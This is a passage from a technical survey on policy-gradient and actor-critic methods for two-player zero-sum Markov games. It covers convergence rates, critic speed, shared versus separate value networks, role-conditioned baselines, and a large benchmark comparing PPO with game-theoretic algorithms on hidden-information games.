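η ≤ 10^-4 · √((1−γ)^5 / S)

which is 3·10^-7 for one state at γ = 0.9, and 5·10^-10 for the small version of Wang and Klabjan's pursuit game. Leaving out the constants hidden in the order notation, one state and an average exploitability of 0.1 then require about 5·10^20 iterations. The bound on the last policies is weaker still. In the one-state game with Top and Bottom, C is only about 0.04 once rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, because playing Top too often costs player 1 very little. The bound says nothing there until T exceeds 10^35.

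These numbers come from the proof technique, which has to cover every game. In matching pennies repeated forever at γ = 0.9, the critic adds the same amount to every cell of the matrix, so it has no effect on the updates. The method converges quickly there with steps of 0.3, a million times larger than the theorem allows.

### Entropy regularisation and faster rates

Cen and Chi present the algorithm as one case of a general template. A policy step applies any matrix-game method to the current payoff matrices, and a value step moves the critic part of the way towards a new estimate. If the policy step solves each matrix exactly and the critic moves all the way to the matrix's value, the template reduces to repeated application of Shapley's operator. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) also builds its framework on separating these two steps. Because of this separation, one can replace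 the matrix-game method without redesigning the critic.

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus of strength τ for both players. With the bonus, the game's equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but keep some probability on all of them. The last policies approach this equilibrium exponentially, with the error shrinking by a factor of 1 − ητ per iteration, where the learning rate η is of order (1−γ)³/S.

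The critic uses a small, constant step size ητ here. This step size need not go to zero because, with the bonus, each matrix game has a single equilibrium that moves smoothly as the critic changes, so the players can follow it without falling further and further behind.

To get within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, τ has to be roughly proportional to ε. The number of iterations is then of order

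S / ((1−γ)^5 ε)

up to logarithms. For one state, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^6, again without the hidden constants. The bound also grows only linearly with the number of states, whereas the average-exploitability bound of Wei and colleagues requires a number of iterations proportional to S³ at the largest permitted step. The entropy-regularised bound contains no constant like C, so one can compute it, apart from universal constants, before solving the game. Cen and Chi list a better dependence on S and 1/(1−γ) as an open problem.

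Cen and Chi note that in matrix games the entropy bonus is enough to make the last policies converge without optimism, but only with a learning rate of order τ, in line with the condition found for matching pennies. Reaching accuracy ε then takes about 1/ε² iterations. Adding optimism allows a learning rate of up to 1/4 for small τ and reduces the number of iterations to about 1/ε.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the method to games with more than two players in which rewards come from pairwise interactions and sum to zero across all players. The 1/ε rate still holds, but only for games of fixed length with known rules. In the discounted version of these games, computing even an approximate stationary equilibrium is intractable in general, under standard complexity assumptions.

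### Learning from samples

All the rates so far assume that the players can compute exact expected payoffs. For players who don't know the game's rules, Wei and colleagues freeze the policies for L steps of play in each iteration and mix in a little random exploration. The players estimate each action's payoff by averaging the observed rewards plus γ times the critic's value of the next state. As in PPO, they collect each batch with fixed policies, but they use it for only one update. Keeping the estimation error below e takes a batch of about 1/e³ steps.

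The players never see each other's actions, but they must visit every state often enough. Wei and colleagues therefore assume a finite bound on the expected time to travel between any two states under *every* pair of stationary policies. This assumption is strong, and the pursuit game violates it because play never leaves its current state if every animal stays put.

Other methods slow the critic in different ways. Chen and colleagues published a payoff-based method in 2023 that keeps the value estimates fixed during an inner loop of play and updates them only at the end, as Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, describe it. Donmez and colleagues replaced the loop with three continuous processes that run at different speeds:

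- A fast critic learns the value of each of the player's own actions.
- The actor moves at an intermediate speed towards the action that the fast critic rates highest, with some exploration.
- A slow critic learns the state values that the fast critic uses for the future.

The step sizes at step k are k^-a for the fast critic, k^-b for the actor and 1/k for the slow critic, with 1/2 < a < b < 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, for example, they are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. Each player has its own critics, so the two players' estimates may not be exact opposites at first, but they become so in the limit.

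Donmez and colleagues prove that the most either player could gain by changing strategy eventually falls to at most 2e/(1−γ)² times the largest reward, where e is the exploration rate. With e = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 2, while returns lie between −10 and 10. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it requires that play can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the players do. The paper only outlines the zero-sum proof, since its main contribution concerns games in which all players share the same reward. The actor follows best responses instead of policy gradients, so the result supports using a slow critic but does not cover gradient-based actors.

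Zhang's algorithm of October 2026 uses separate tables to estimate values and to define the payoff matrices, two tasks that a single slow critic has to combine. The value estimates have to average out noise and follow the changing policies, which favours quick updates, but the payoff matrices should stay still. The first table is a fast running average of the observed targets. The second, which defines the matrices, changes only after every state has supplied at least one new transition. Each change moves it a little towards the first table, with a cap on the size of the correction.

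A penalty keeps the policies away from zero probabilities, and its strength τ falls more slowly when the two tables disagree. Exploitability is roughly proportional to τ, and reaching a given τ takes about 1/τ⁴ steps, so exploitability after t steps is roughly proportional to t^(-1/4). Zhang reports that Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that players who cannot see each other's actions cannot improve on this exponent for mean-square convergence of the last policies, even in matrix games.

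| Result | Setting | Main assumption | Guarantee for both players' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | exact payoffs | very small learning rate | last pair, squared distance of order 1/T |
| *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* | exact payoffs | small learning rate | last pair, about 1/ε iterations |
| Wei and colleagues | samples | bounded travel times | last pair, exploitability t^(-1/8) |
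| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | samples | bounded travel times, no periodic play | last pair, expected exploitability t^(-1/8) |
| Donmez and colleagues | samples | any state can follow any other | limit proportional to exploration, no rate |
| Zhang | samples | bounded travel times | every pair, exploitability t^(-1/4) |

Both t^(-1/8) figures come from Zhang's comparison. At that rate, halving exploitability takes 256 times as many steps, compared with 16 times at t^(-1/4). But the newer bound is still too large to use for planning a training run. With two actions per player, expected travel times of up to 10 steps and γ = 0.9, it gives about 3·10^16 steps to reach an exploitability of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

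### From slow critics to target networks

A target network in deep learning can serve a different purpose from a slow critic, though the two look similar. Nash-DQN, from the 2022 paper by Ding, Su and colleagues on non-exploitable strategies, adapts DQN to zero-sum Markov games. Its network estimates a value for every pair of actions in a state. The training target is the observed reward plus γ times the equilibrium value of the next state's matrix of action-pair values. The algorithm computes this equilibrium value from the target network, a periodically refreshed copy of the main network.

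If the network fitted its targets perfectly between refreshes, each refresh would apply Shapley's operator once, so 22 refreshes at γ = 0.9 would reduce the error at least tenfold. The algorithm solves each matrix game outright, so the frozen copy is needed only to keep the regression targets stable. In Wei and colleagues' method, by contrast, the players learn by gradient steps and need time to adjust as the critic changes.

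A copy updated as an exponential moving average of the live critic is closer to the constant critic step in the entropy-regularised method. Deep learning commonly uses an averaging rate of 0.005, which Wei and colleagues' schedule reaches after about 4,200 iterations at γ = 0.9. The similarity is loose because the copy averages network weights, while the theorems apply to averaged values.

None of these convergence proofs covers neural networks or PPO's clipped ratio. The actor-critic results all assume a table of states, and Wei and colleagues leave function approximation to future work. Zhang's algorithm clips corrections to the values, not probability ratios. Winnicki and Srikant go furthest towards function approximation, proving an error bound for value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. The bound is proportional to how badly the features fit the values, and it requires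 enough lookahead for the chosen features. The policies still come from solving matrix games.

PPO's usual advantage estimates also differ from those in the theory. In the theorems, an action's payoff is one step of reward plus the critic's value of the next state, which corresponds to λ = 0 in generalised advantage estimation. Slowing the critic therefore steadies the payoffs directly. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the critic's value of the next state enters the advantage with a weight of 0.045 instead of 0.9, and including its values for all later states raises the total only to 0.31. Most of the estimate comes from rewards collected under the current policies, which change as fast as the policies do. Adding a slow target critic to PPO without lowering λ would therefore do little to slow changes in the local games, and lowering λ would add more of the critic's bias to the advantages.

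## One value network or two

Anyone training two players has to decide how much of the critic to share, as well as how fast it should change. "Shared critic" can mean three different things:

- Both players use one value function.
- The actor and the critic share network layers.
- The critic sees both players' information, including what the actor can't see.

A system can combine these in any way, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

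### One value function with a sign flip

In a fully observed zero-sum game, whatever player 1 expects to win from a state, player 2 expects to lose. Wang and Klabjan therefore define both players' advantages with a single value function V:

A₁(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − V(s)
A₂(s, b) = Q₂(s, b) + V(s)

The same holds for estimates from samples. If both players share one critic V̂, player 2's one-step error is −r − γV̂(s′) + V̂(s), which is −δ. Generalised advantage estimation sums these errors with the same weights for both players, so player 2's estimate is minus player 1's at every step. One network is therefore enough, though the 2018 pursuit solver used two.

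In games where the players take turns, programs often give the network the position from the viewpoint of the player to move. The value of the next position is then the opponent's, so its sign must be reversed when computing the error. Suppose a position is worth 0.2 to the player to move, and the next one is worth −0.2 to the opponent. Without discounting, the correct error is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but leaving the sign unchanged gives −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4.

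The identity holds only if both values refer to the same pair of policies, so it fails if each player trains against a different opponent, such as an old copy of the other player. The rewards must also remain zero-sum, and they do not if each player's reward includes a bonus for its own randomness.

Negating one player's value estimate to get the other's also fails when players have hidden information. Suppose each player is independently dealt a high or low card with equal probability, a high card beats a low one for a payoff of 1, and equal cards give a payoff of 0. A player expects to win 0.5 with a high card and lose 0.5 with a low one, so the two players' expectations add up to 1 if both cards are high and −1 if both are low. The expectations sum to zero on average over all deals but not in every deal, so each player needs value estimates based on its own card.

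Two value networks can take different observations as input and learn at different speeds, but their estimates need not sum to zero. In the one-state game from the first section, the state is worth 0.990 to player 1. If player 1's critic estimates 1.10 and player 2's critic estimates −0.90, the local game is no longer zero-sum. At its equilibrium, each player mixes to make the other indifferent, so player 2's critic determines player 1's policy and vice versa. Player 1 plays Top with probability 0.138 and player 2 plays Left with probability 0.010, but the correct probability is 0.089 for both.

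The disagreement can at least be detected, because the two estimates sum to 0.20 instead of zero, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.10 or more. A single critic with a sign flip always gives a sum of zero, so this check can't reveal its errors.

### A baseline that ignores the role

Suppose the first mover wins 60% of games under the current policies, and a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss −1. Moving first is then worth 0.2 and moving second −0.2. A baseline that doesn't take the role as input averages the two values, which gives zero.

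| Outcome | Advantage with the correct baseline | Advantage with the role-blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | 0.8 | 1 |
| First mover loses | −1.2 | −1 |
| Second mover wins | 1.2 | 1 |
| Second mover loses | −0.8 | −1 |

Every first-mover advantage is 0.2 too high and every second-mover advantage 0.2 too low. These offsets don't depend on the action, so they leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. They add a little variance, raising the mean squared advantage from 0.96 to 1. If the first mover won 90% of games, the increase would be from 0.36 to 1, a much stronger reason to account for the role.

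Two runs with the same expected update can still take different paths. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied this for a single learner that faces several versions of one task. In one example, the two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 in an easy version, and 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. A critic that cannot tell the versions apart approaches 0.6, so it gives the worse action in the easy version an advantage of +0.3 and the better action in the hard version an advantage of −0.4. They prove that the policy still converges to the better action, but that some updates along the way keep making that action less likely. With a separate baseline for each version, every update after some point makes the better action more likely.

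The proof assumes one learner, exact baselines and an action that is best in every version. Neither player has such an action at a mixed equilibrium, so the guarantee of converging to the same result does not apply to two players there.

Bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own prediction in place of later rewards, can turn the offset into bias. Suppose the critic is 0.2 too low for the first mover in every state, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0. An action that ends the game looks 0.2 too good. An action that continues the game looks only 0.02 too good, because the critic also undervalues the next state, which takes off 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This biases the first mover by 0.18 towards ending the game and the second mover by the same amount towards prolonging it. The bias falls to about 0.06 in a long game at λ = 0.95, and disappears at λ = 1.

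PPO's clip produces a different bias. Suppose a player has two actions and chooses the better one, which is worth 0.1 more, 20% of the time. The correct advantages are 0.08 and −0.02. If PPO fully optimises the clipped objective with ε = 0.2, the better action's probability rises to 0.36. For a first mover with the role-blind baseline, the advantages become 0.28 and 0.18. Because both are positive, samples of the worse action now favour raising its probability, and the better action's probability rises only to 0.24.

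The direction is right, but the step is a quarter of the proper size. A second mover in the same position still reaches 0.36. When the player already chooses the better action 80% of the time, the second mover is slower, reaching 0.84 instead of 0.96. The baseline thus unintentionally makes the two roles learn at different speeds.

A neural critic can often infer the role even when it isn't an explicit input, for example from the number of pieces on the board. Role-blindness is mainly a problem when the baseline is a single number or the observation does not reveal the role.

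### Role-conditioned baselines in language-model self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by having one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward is the result of the game. There is no value network. Each game and role has its own baseline b, a running average of past returns R:

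b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, and then advantage = R − b

The new return enters the baseline before the subtraction, which looks like a mistake but only multiplies the advantage by 0.95.

Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of training. With them, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 40% to 47%. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, also uses role-conditioned advantages.

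The comparison run had no baseline, which is almost the same as having one that ignores the role. In a zero-sum game, every match adds a return and its negative, so a single average over both roles would stay close to zero. The comparison therefore approximately tests whether the baseline needs to depend on the role.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. An offset of 0.2 adds about 4% to the mean squared advantage, which seems too little to make a model stop reasoning. The roles may have been much more unequal for these models, or long text generation may be unusually sensitive to noise. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark scores but not exploitability, although Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate it exactly.

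Liu, Meng and colleagues isolate the critic's effect better, though with only one learner. They trained PPO on two versions of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with different gravity that the actor could not observe directly. Returns came close to 200 when the critic had a separate output for each version, but were lower and varied more between runs when it had one shared output. The extra output made no difference when both versions had the same gravity. Adding one learned constant per version to the shared critic recovered only part of the gain, because the right correction varied from state to state. SPIRAL's baselines are constants of this kind, so they may not remove all of the offset when one role's advantage grows or shrinks during a game.

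Giving the critic the identity of the current version also helped in larger tests. On 100 terrains of a simulated walking task, critics given the terrain's identity raised the average return on unseen terrains from 90.7 to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on the design. Across 16 Procgen video games, the same two designs raised normalised returns on unseen levels by 21.2% or 40.8%. The better design in both cases was one network with a separate output for each version. On the walking task, giving every terrain its own value network made learning much slower.

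For two players, this favours one network with an output for each role over two full networks. The case is weaker than it was for the terrains, because two networks split the data between two roles at most, and in a simultaneous-move game both networks can learn from every transition.

### Adding up the rewards

The two players can share a critic without sharing a reward. Methods for cooperative teams often train every player on the team's total or average reward. In a zero-sum game both are always zero, so the critic learns to predict zero, every advantage is then zero, and the actors have nothing to learn from. An entropy bonus would still move the actors to even odds, which is the equilibrium of matching pennies, so a test on that game could make a broken method look successful.

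*NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tests MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on a family of two-player games with two actions each and a parameter α. At α = 1 the game is matching pennies. In this test, MAPPO maximised the average of the two players' returns, which is always zero in matching pennies, so it stayed near its starting point, and the paper reports no result for it at α = 1. The table gives the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating.

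| α | NePPO | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.036 | did not converge | 1.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | did not converge | 1.700 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.011 | none reported |

MAPPO does worst when the game is almost zero-sum. At α = 0.8, the total payoff varies only between 0.30 and 0.45 across the four outcomes, but this small common interest is enough to make MAPPO pick the outcome with the highest total. That outcome is not an equilibrium, because player 1 gets −0.7 and could get 1 by switching.

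Independent PPO's low figure at α = 1 is weak evidence that it converges in matching pennies, because a new network usually starts close to even odds, which is already the equilibrium. Independent PPO cycled at α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. NePPO replaces the average with a common objective that it adjusts until neither player gains much by deviating. In this test, the objective was a peak at an adjustable pair of policies, so finding the equilibrium meant searching over two numbers.

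The same problem affects an older method for general games. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, look for an equilibrium by minimising a total over all players and states. Each term is the difference between a player's estimated value and what its policy earns according to the current estimates. Constraints require that no action earns more than the estimated value. In their sampled algorithm, a player's own error sets the size of each policy change, while a running average of *all* players' summed errors sets the direction:

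Σ over players j of [ rⱼ + γVⱼ(s′) − Vⱼ(s) ]

In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards sum to zero. If their value estimates start at zero, the estimates also sum to zero throughout learning, so the policies never change. This is why Wang and Klabjan ruled the method out as a benchmark. If the estimates start out unbalanced, their sum shrinks toward zero as the critics learn. Once the values cancel, the objective is zero for every pair of policies, so only the constraints distinguish an equilibrium from any other pair.

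Prasad and colleagues suggest repeating the action when the direction is zero, and then assume that no false stopping points remain. That assumption fails in a zero-sum game, where repeating the action gives zero again. The problem could not appear in their experiments because they used general-sum games, including one with 810,000 states.

The remedy is to give each actor an advantage based on its own reward. A single critic can still supply both advantages, with the sign reversed for player 2.

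### Critics that see the opponent's information

In a game with hidden information, the critic can take both players' observations as input during training, because only the actor is used after training. This does not bias the policy gradient, since a baseline may depend on anything that the current action does not affect, including the opponent's cards. The extra information also reduces variance. In the card example above, the result is 0 or 1. A critic given only a high card predicts 0.5, but one given both cards predicts the result exactly.

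Player 2's expected return given both players' full histories is again the negative of player 1's, so a critic that takes both histories as input can use one network for both players.

The best-known measurement comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave its value function the opponent's observations during training (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). In a simplified set-up with one map and one match-up, the average win rate was 82% with this information and 22% without it.

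The difference is striking, but it is weak evidence about equilibrium because Vinyals and colleagues trained the agent in this comparison against fixed opponents, to avoid the complications of two learners. The result shows that the extra information helps an agent learn a response to a given set of opponents, but not whether two learners with such critics end up less exploitable. AlphaStar also used an actor-critic method other than PPO.

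*Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) is closer to equilibrium theory. It uses a sampled version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for solving games such as poker that tracks how much each player regrets not choosing other actions. Baselines that used the full hidden state gave much lower variance and faster convergence than earlier baselines without it. This is good evidence that hidden information helps value estimation in such games, but the method does not use policy gradients.

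### Layers shared by actor and critic

Many PPO implementations use one network body with two outputs, one for the action probabilities and one for the value. This saves computation, and the actor can benefit from features the critic learns. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that when they separated the networks, the actor's representation focused on information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's encoded values and the dynamics of the environment. The separate critic also influenced exploration and which data the agent collected.

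Their work concerns single-agent learning. In a game, sharing layers between the actor and critic carries an additional risk. When the opponent changes, the critic's targets change, and fitting them alters the shared layers. The policy can then move even if all advantages are zero. PPO's clip does not prevent this, because it can remove the policy objective's gradient but does not affect the critic's loss. Mixed equilibria seem especially vulnerable, since a small change in the action probabilities lets the opponent exploit the policy.

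The scale of the returns also matters. Repeating matching pennies endlessly at γ = 0.9 can make returns ten times larger than in a single round, and squared errors a hundred times larger. Unless the program rescales the returns or gives the critic's loss less weight, that loss can dominate the updates to the shared layers.

How much any of this affects exploitability is unknown. Phasic policy gradient, which trains the actor and critic in separate phases, performed about as well as PPO in a large comparison on hidden-information games. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the result does not isolate the effect of sharing layers.

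### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary just one of these three choices in a policy-gradient method with two opposed learners and measure the effect on exploitability. SPIRAL changes only the baseline, but it measures benchmark scores. AlphaStar's comparison changes only the critic's input, but its opponents are fixed. The experiments by Liu, Meng and colleagues are the best controlled, but they have no opponent.

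The test would not take much work, because Fan and Farina already computed exact exploitability for independent PPO in three games with hidden information. Someone could keep their actors, clip width and regularisation fixed, and compare separate critics for each player with a shared critic that has an output per role and with a critic that sees both hands. It would also be useful to add a fully observed game with simultaneous moves. In such a game, one network with a sign flip and two separate networks have exactly the same target, so any difference in exploitability would have to come from how well they fit it.

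## A comparison of PPO with game-theoretic algorithms over 7,000 runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested PPO on five games with hidden information, in a 2025 study that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. PPO matched or beat deep-learning versions of older algorithms with convergence guarantees. Many researchers had turned to those algorithms because they concluded from the cycling in games like matching pennies that plain self-play with PPO would fail whenever players have to randomise. Their papers used PPO mostly as a weak baseline.

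### The alternatives to plain self-play

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies converge to equilibrium. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) introduced the deep-learning version, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). One network learns a best response with DQN, and another learns the average policy by imitating the first network's past play.

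Double oracle keeps a list of policies and finds the equilibrium of a "metagame" in which each player picks one policy from the list. It then adds a best response to that equilibrium and repeats. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to find the best responses.

At every decision point, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks how much the player would have gained from each action, called the regret, and favours the actions with the most regret. The average policy converges to equilibrium, usually faster than in fictitious play or double oracle. ESCHER, a deep-learning version from 2023, learns the values of complete game histories and uses these values to estimate regrets.

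All of these methods are hard to use with neural networks. Fictitious play and double oracle solve a full reinforcement-learning problem in every round, and may need many rounds. Sampled CFR usually divides payoffs by the probability of the sampled line of play, which makes the estimates very noisy in long games. ESCHER avoids the division but has to explore uniformly at random. On a nine-cell board, for example, a player who places pieces at random follows any particular line of four placements only about once in 3,000 games. Because the guarantees cover only average policies, each method also needs an extra step to produce a usable policy.

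### Magnetic mirror descent

A newer algorithm suggested that self-play needed much less repair. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, proposed magnetic mirror descent (MMD), in which both players update their current policies by the same rule. At each decision point, the next policy π maximises

Σ π(a)q(a) − α KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

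where q(a) is the value of action a against the current opponent, ρ is the reference policy, π_t is the current policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a table of probabilities, the solution is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(ηq(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

When α = 0, MMD is multiplicative weights, which drifts away from mixed equilibria. When α is positive and η is small enough, the latest policies approach a regularised equilibrium exponentially fast. Sokota and colleagues found MMD competitive with CFR in games small enough for tabular methods, and it also did well with neural networks.

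PPO has a counterpart to each of the three terms:

| Purpose | MMD | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise return | Σ π(a)q(a) | probability ratio times advantage |
| Pull towards a reference policy | α KL(π ‖ ρ) | entropy bonus |
| Limit the step | (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t) | clip on the probability ratio |

If ρ is uniform, the pull is exactly an entropy bonus, because the divergence from ρ is then a constant minus the entropy. These parallels led Rudolph and colleagues to propose what they call the policy gradient hypothesis, that properly tuned generic policy-gradient methods do at least as well in these games as deep methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

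### Five games with exact exploitability

Testing the hypothesis requires games that are large enough to need neural networks but small enough to compute exact best responses. Earlier papers mostly used Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. In the earlier work that the study surveys, the largest game with exactly computed exploitability had about 25,000 information states.

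| Game | Information states | Value to the first mover |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe are Hex and tic-tac-toe on nine cells with the opponent's pieces hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until someone calls "liar". The 20 possible claims have a fixed order, so each subset of them corresponds to one possible bidding history. With 2^20 bidding histories and 15 possible rolls, the game has 15.7 million information states.

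To compute exploitability, the program represents each policy by the probabilities that the player's own choices lead to each information state and action. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's probabilities, and the program finds a best response by working backwards from the last decisions. It generates the payoff matrix piece by piece instead of storing it. One evaluation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

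Games of this size also test how well the network generalises to situations it hasn't seen, whereas in Leduc poker the players meet the same few situations again and again. Each training run lasted 10 million steps, so a run of Abrupt Dark Hex would have missed 63% of the information states even if every step had reached a new one. A best response can steer play towards the situations where the network generalises badly.

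### The runs and the results

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms: PPO, MMD, phasic policy gradient (PPG), NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, a policy-gradient method with a moving reference policy. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random hyperparameter settings with 3 random seeds each. They then reran the five best settings with 10 new seeds, so that lucky seeds in the first round would not inflate the final results. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs together took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

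PPO's starting settings came mostly from OpenSpiel, a library of games and learning algorithms. Each batch had 1,024 steps, and PPO made four passes over it with a clip width of 0.1. The search multiplied most settings by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8, but kept γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95.

PPO, MMD and PPG had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly level with one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO did poorly apart from occasional successes in Dark Hex.

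Direct matches gave a similar ranking. The table shows PPO's average return against five of the other algorithms when each player moves first in half the games. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | MMD | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
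| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In Liar's Dice, for example, PPO won about 55% of its games against NFSP and 75% against PSRO.

Dark Hex differs from the other games because the first mover has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Neither player needs to randomise, which may be why PSRO, whose best responses are deterministic, sometimes found an exact equilibrium there. Every policy of the second mover is an equilibrium policy, since all of them lose to best play, so exploitability in Dark Hex measures only how well an algorithm plays as the first mover.

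In matches against PSRO, the policy-gradient methods generally won by more than a near-equilibrium policy did. This doesn't make them better than equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy is designed to protect against losses, not to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes.

The best policies were still some distance from equilibrium. To check their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues trained adversaries against the policies it produced after 10 million steps. They measured exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, in line with the original MMD results. An adversary that gains 0.20 wins 60% of its games, and an exact best response would win at least as many.

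### Why PPO had looked weak

Low default entropy coefficients explain much of PPO's poor reputation. Across the five games, the generic policy-gradient methods did best on average with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used libraries set PPO's default between 0 and 0.01, at most a fifth of the low end of that range. Those defaults suit single-agent problems, but two agents learning against each other need stronger regularisation to stop their policies from cycling.

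These coefficients are not directly comparable to τ in the matching-pennies calculation, because the runs rescaled the advantages in each batch to unit variance. If the raw advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 with rescaling has the same effect as 0.025 without it.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest as further reasons that researchers who expected PPO to fail had little incentive to tune it, and that many of them could compare settings only through direct matches. Match results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a setting that beats one opponent may do worse against another.

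In some comparisons, PPO also had a different task from the other algorithms. In one of Ding's experiments, trained exploiters beat a PPO policy 99% of the time, but that policy had been trained in a single-player mode. The exploiters also won more than half of their games against every two-player algorithm in the comparison, so none of them had reached equilibrium either.

### What the parity says about clipping

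Before the study, MMD's better reputation had two plausible explanations. Its KL penalty might limit the policy's steps better than PPO's clip does, or nobody had tuned PPO properly. PPO and MMD performed comparably in the study, which favours the second.

The comparison gives limited evidence about clipping, however, because all three generic methods (PPO, MMD and PPG) used the clip, and the study ran none of them without it or with another limit in its place. The study's MMD is the PPO program with an added penalty on divergence from the previous policy. PPG also trains its actor on the clipped objective, but adds a separate training phase for the critic. The comparison therefore shows that PPO's clip did about as well alone as with either addition.

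The added penalty was also too weak to have much effect. Its default coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to η = 20 in the MMD update. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, restate that MMD provably converges in a matrix game with payoffs between −1 and 1 only when η is smaller than α. The default α was 0.05. Even the strongest penalty in the search, with a coefficient of 0.4, corresponds to η = 2.5.

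Suppose two actions start with equal probability and one is worth 0.1 more. A full MMD update with η = 20 and α = 0.05 would raise the better action's probability to 0.73. A clip width of 0.1 removes the incentive to raise it beyond 0.55. At the default settings, the clip and the small number of gradient steps must have been the main limits on how far the policy moved.

### How far the ranking holds

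Four of the five games are similar. They are played on nine cells, involve no dice or cards, hide only the opponent's moves, and give a reward only at the end. Liar's Dice differs on most of these points and produced the same ranking, which is some evidence that the ranking generalizes, but Rudolph and colleagues do not expect it to hold in every game with hidden information.

The starting settings may have favoured the policy-gradient methods. Their entropy coefficient came from the original work on MMD, which used two of the same games. The defaults for NFSP and R-NaD came mostly from examples for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. PSRO trained each best response for 1,000 games by default and 8,000 at most, which is very little for a game with millions of information states. NFSP and PSRO also trained a separate network for each player, while PPO, MMD and PPG used one network for both players,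 so it could learn from the experience of both. The study did not test how much this sharing helped.

Yu and colleagues gave the older methods, NFSP and PSRO, a better chance by training their best responses with PPO instead of DQN and matching the training budgets across methods at up to 250,000 updates. They computed exact exploitability in four games, including Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. NFSP and PSRO still often learned more slowly than the regularised methods, and in some games they never caught up.

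In larger versions of the test, where computing exact exploitability is infeasible, Yu and colleagues played every algorithm against their own, which adds a periodically refreshed reference policy to PPO. MMD tied with it in a bigger Liar's Dice and in Battleship, while NFSP and PSRO lost to it by 0.09 to 0.17 per game. They also found that a regularisation strength of 0.2 worked well for all three regularised methods in two small poker games, which is consistent with the upper end of the range from the 7,000 runs.

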